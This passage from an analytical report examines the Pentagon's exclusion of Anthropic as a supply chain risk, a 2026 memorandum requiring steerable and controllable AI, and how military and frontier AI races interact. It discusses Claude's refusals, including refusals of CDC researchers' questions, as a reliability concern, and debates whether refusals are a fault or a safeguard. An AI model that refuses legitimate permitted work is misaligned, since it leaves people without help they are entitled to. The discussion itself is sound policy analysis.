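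In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic meant well. But he reasoned that because the company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the Pentagon could worry that a defence system using it might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and warned that contractors who didn't accept the defence secretary's demands could now be labelled supply chain risks too.

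Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence in the Washington case included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. Refusals to answer questions about disease therefore counted against the military use of a different version of the model.

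On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but the broader ban remains blocked (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

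On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description of the terms conflicts with the California court's finding that only two limits remained, and with RedState's report that Anthropic allows Claude's use in weapons development.

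The dispute shows that a developer can keep a limit on use even when a powerful customer insists on removing it, but Anthropic's limit applied only to its own model, and the military could get another one. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", though he was describing a rival.

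### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June, which ordered the update of the autonomous weapons directive, also covers general-purpose models. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Under the White House's definitions, a reliable system performs as required under given conditions, a robust one keeps performing when conditions change, a steerable one pursues the objectives people give it, and a controllable one lets people monitor it and take corrective action.

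The memorandum places this duty on government agencies. The contract clauses it mentions have the narrower purpose of preventing companies from acting without the government's approval to disable, degrade or significantly change a system the military depends on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

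The Biden administration sent frontier models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body, for voluntary testing. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Trump's approach brings testing inside the national security agencies. Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency, sees this as a way to manage dependence on technology that the government can't build itself.

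There is a good case that this strengthens safety procedures. Military testers know how the military will use a model and can try it on classified data that its developer may never see. A planned test range would let them test models in more realistic conditions. The ban on remote interference could also help, since an enemy might find and use a switch that a company had kept for itself.

But the agencies that want a model quickly will also judge whether it is ready, and outsiders may see little of the results. The Pentagon had cut its independent testing office a year earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy.

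The memorandum may also lead agencies to treat a model's refusals as a fault rather than a safety measure. Amodei called Claude unreliable for autonomous warfare because it might attack the wrong people, while Katsas accepted the Pentagon's fear that it would be unreliable because it might refuse to attack. If agencies judge reliability mainly by whether a model follows instructions, developers will have a reason to train out refusals, including ones that would have prevented a mistake. The memorandum therefore probably strengthens testing, if the agencies have enough staff, but weakens the limits developers can set.

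### How the incentives combine

People who think the two races are merging can cite three effects. The first is that one fault can affect many uses. If ten military systems each run on their own software, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault in a given month, the chance that all ten fail in the same month is practically zero. If all ten depend on one general model with the same chance of a fault, the chance that they all fail together is 1 per cent. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but an army can cope with one broken system much more easily than with ten at once.

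A contract dispute can have a similar effect. In March 2026 the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. Trump's memorandum calls for several suppliers, which reduces this danger, though models trained in similar ways may share some weaknesses. Shared models also have an advantage, because more users are likely to notice a common fault sooner. But the military can't simply patch Claude, since Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it.

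Second, testing a model for one use doesn't show that it is safe for another. Patriot's automatic mode had this problem over Iraq because it was designed for nearly empty skies. Militaries may switch a general-purpose model between uses much more often. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testing ten different uses this way would require about 300,000 trials.

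Hegseth wants the military to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which would mean 10,000 trials a day. Computers can run that many text prompts, but no army can stage that many realistic drone attacks. Testers could reuse results from the previous model only if they knew that the new one behaved the same way.

Third, military demand may make developers hurry. Hegseth's strategy makes quick delivery of the latest models a main criterion for choosing suppliers, so a developer whose newest model is months old is at a disadvantage. But the direct financial pressure looks weak. Ordinary customers also want the latest model, and Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon.

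Government pressure could matter more than the money. If the armed forces depend on frontier models, officials have another reason to oppose a pause in training. Courts may also be reluctant to intervene. When the Washington court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it said it did not want to manage how the Pentagon acquires AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

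### Why weapons may remain a separate competition

A model is only one part of a weapon. The largest models run on racks of chips in data centres, and a $500 drone can't carry those racks. The drone could reach a data centre by radio, but not when the enemy is jamming the signal. If the link works well enough to consult a distant model, a pilot can usually steer the drone over the same link. Engineers therefore put small, single-purpose programs on board.

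A country can also buy targeting software without joining the race to AGI. Poland signed a five-year deal for Maven on 27 November 2026, at an estimated cost of $300 million. Its defence minister says the Polish armed forces will keep the servers and the data, though *Banner and Backbone* points out that this doesn't settle who will update the software. Poland will still depend on an American company, but its advantage over an enemy with similar software will come from its sensors, ammunition and training. This fits Scharre's view that armies are competing to adopt AI.

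Military doctrine also affects how many mistakes an army makes when using a model. Two armies could use the same model to find targets, with one requiring an officer to study each target for ten minutes and the other allowing ten seconds. The second army would make more mistakes, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

| Use | What a general-purpose model does | What mostly sets the pace |
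|---|---|---|
| **GenAI.mil** | Answers questions and drafts documents | Releases of new commercial models |
| **Agent Network** | May help with anything from planning to strikes | New models, and the work of connecting them to military systems |
| **Final approach of a small attack drone** | Usually nothing, because a small program follows the target | Jamming, hardware and the enemy's countermeasures |

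The two races are therefore hard to separate in planning and targeting but still distinct at the front. That distinction may fade, because larger aircraft can carry more computing power than a cheap drone and developers keep making small models more capable. Connecting sensors to weapons is also partly programming, which frontier models do well. People still have to build the drones and decide when an officer must approve an attack.
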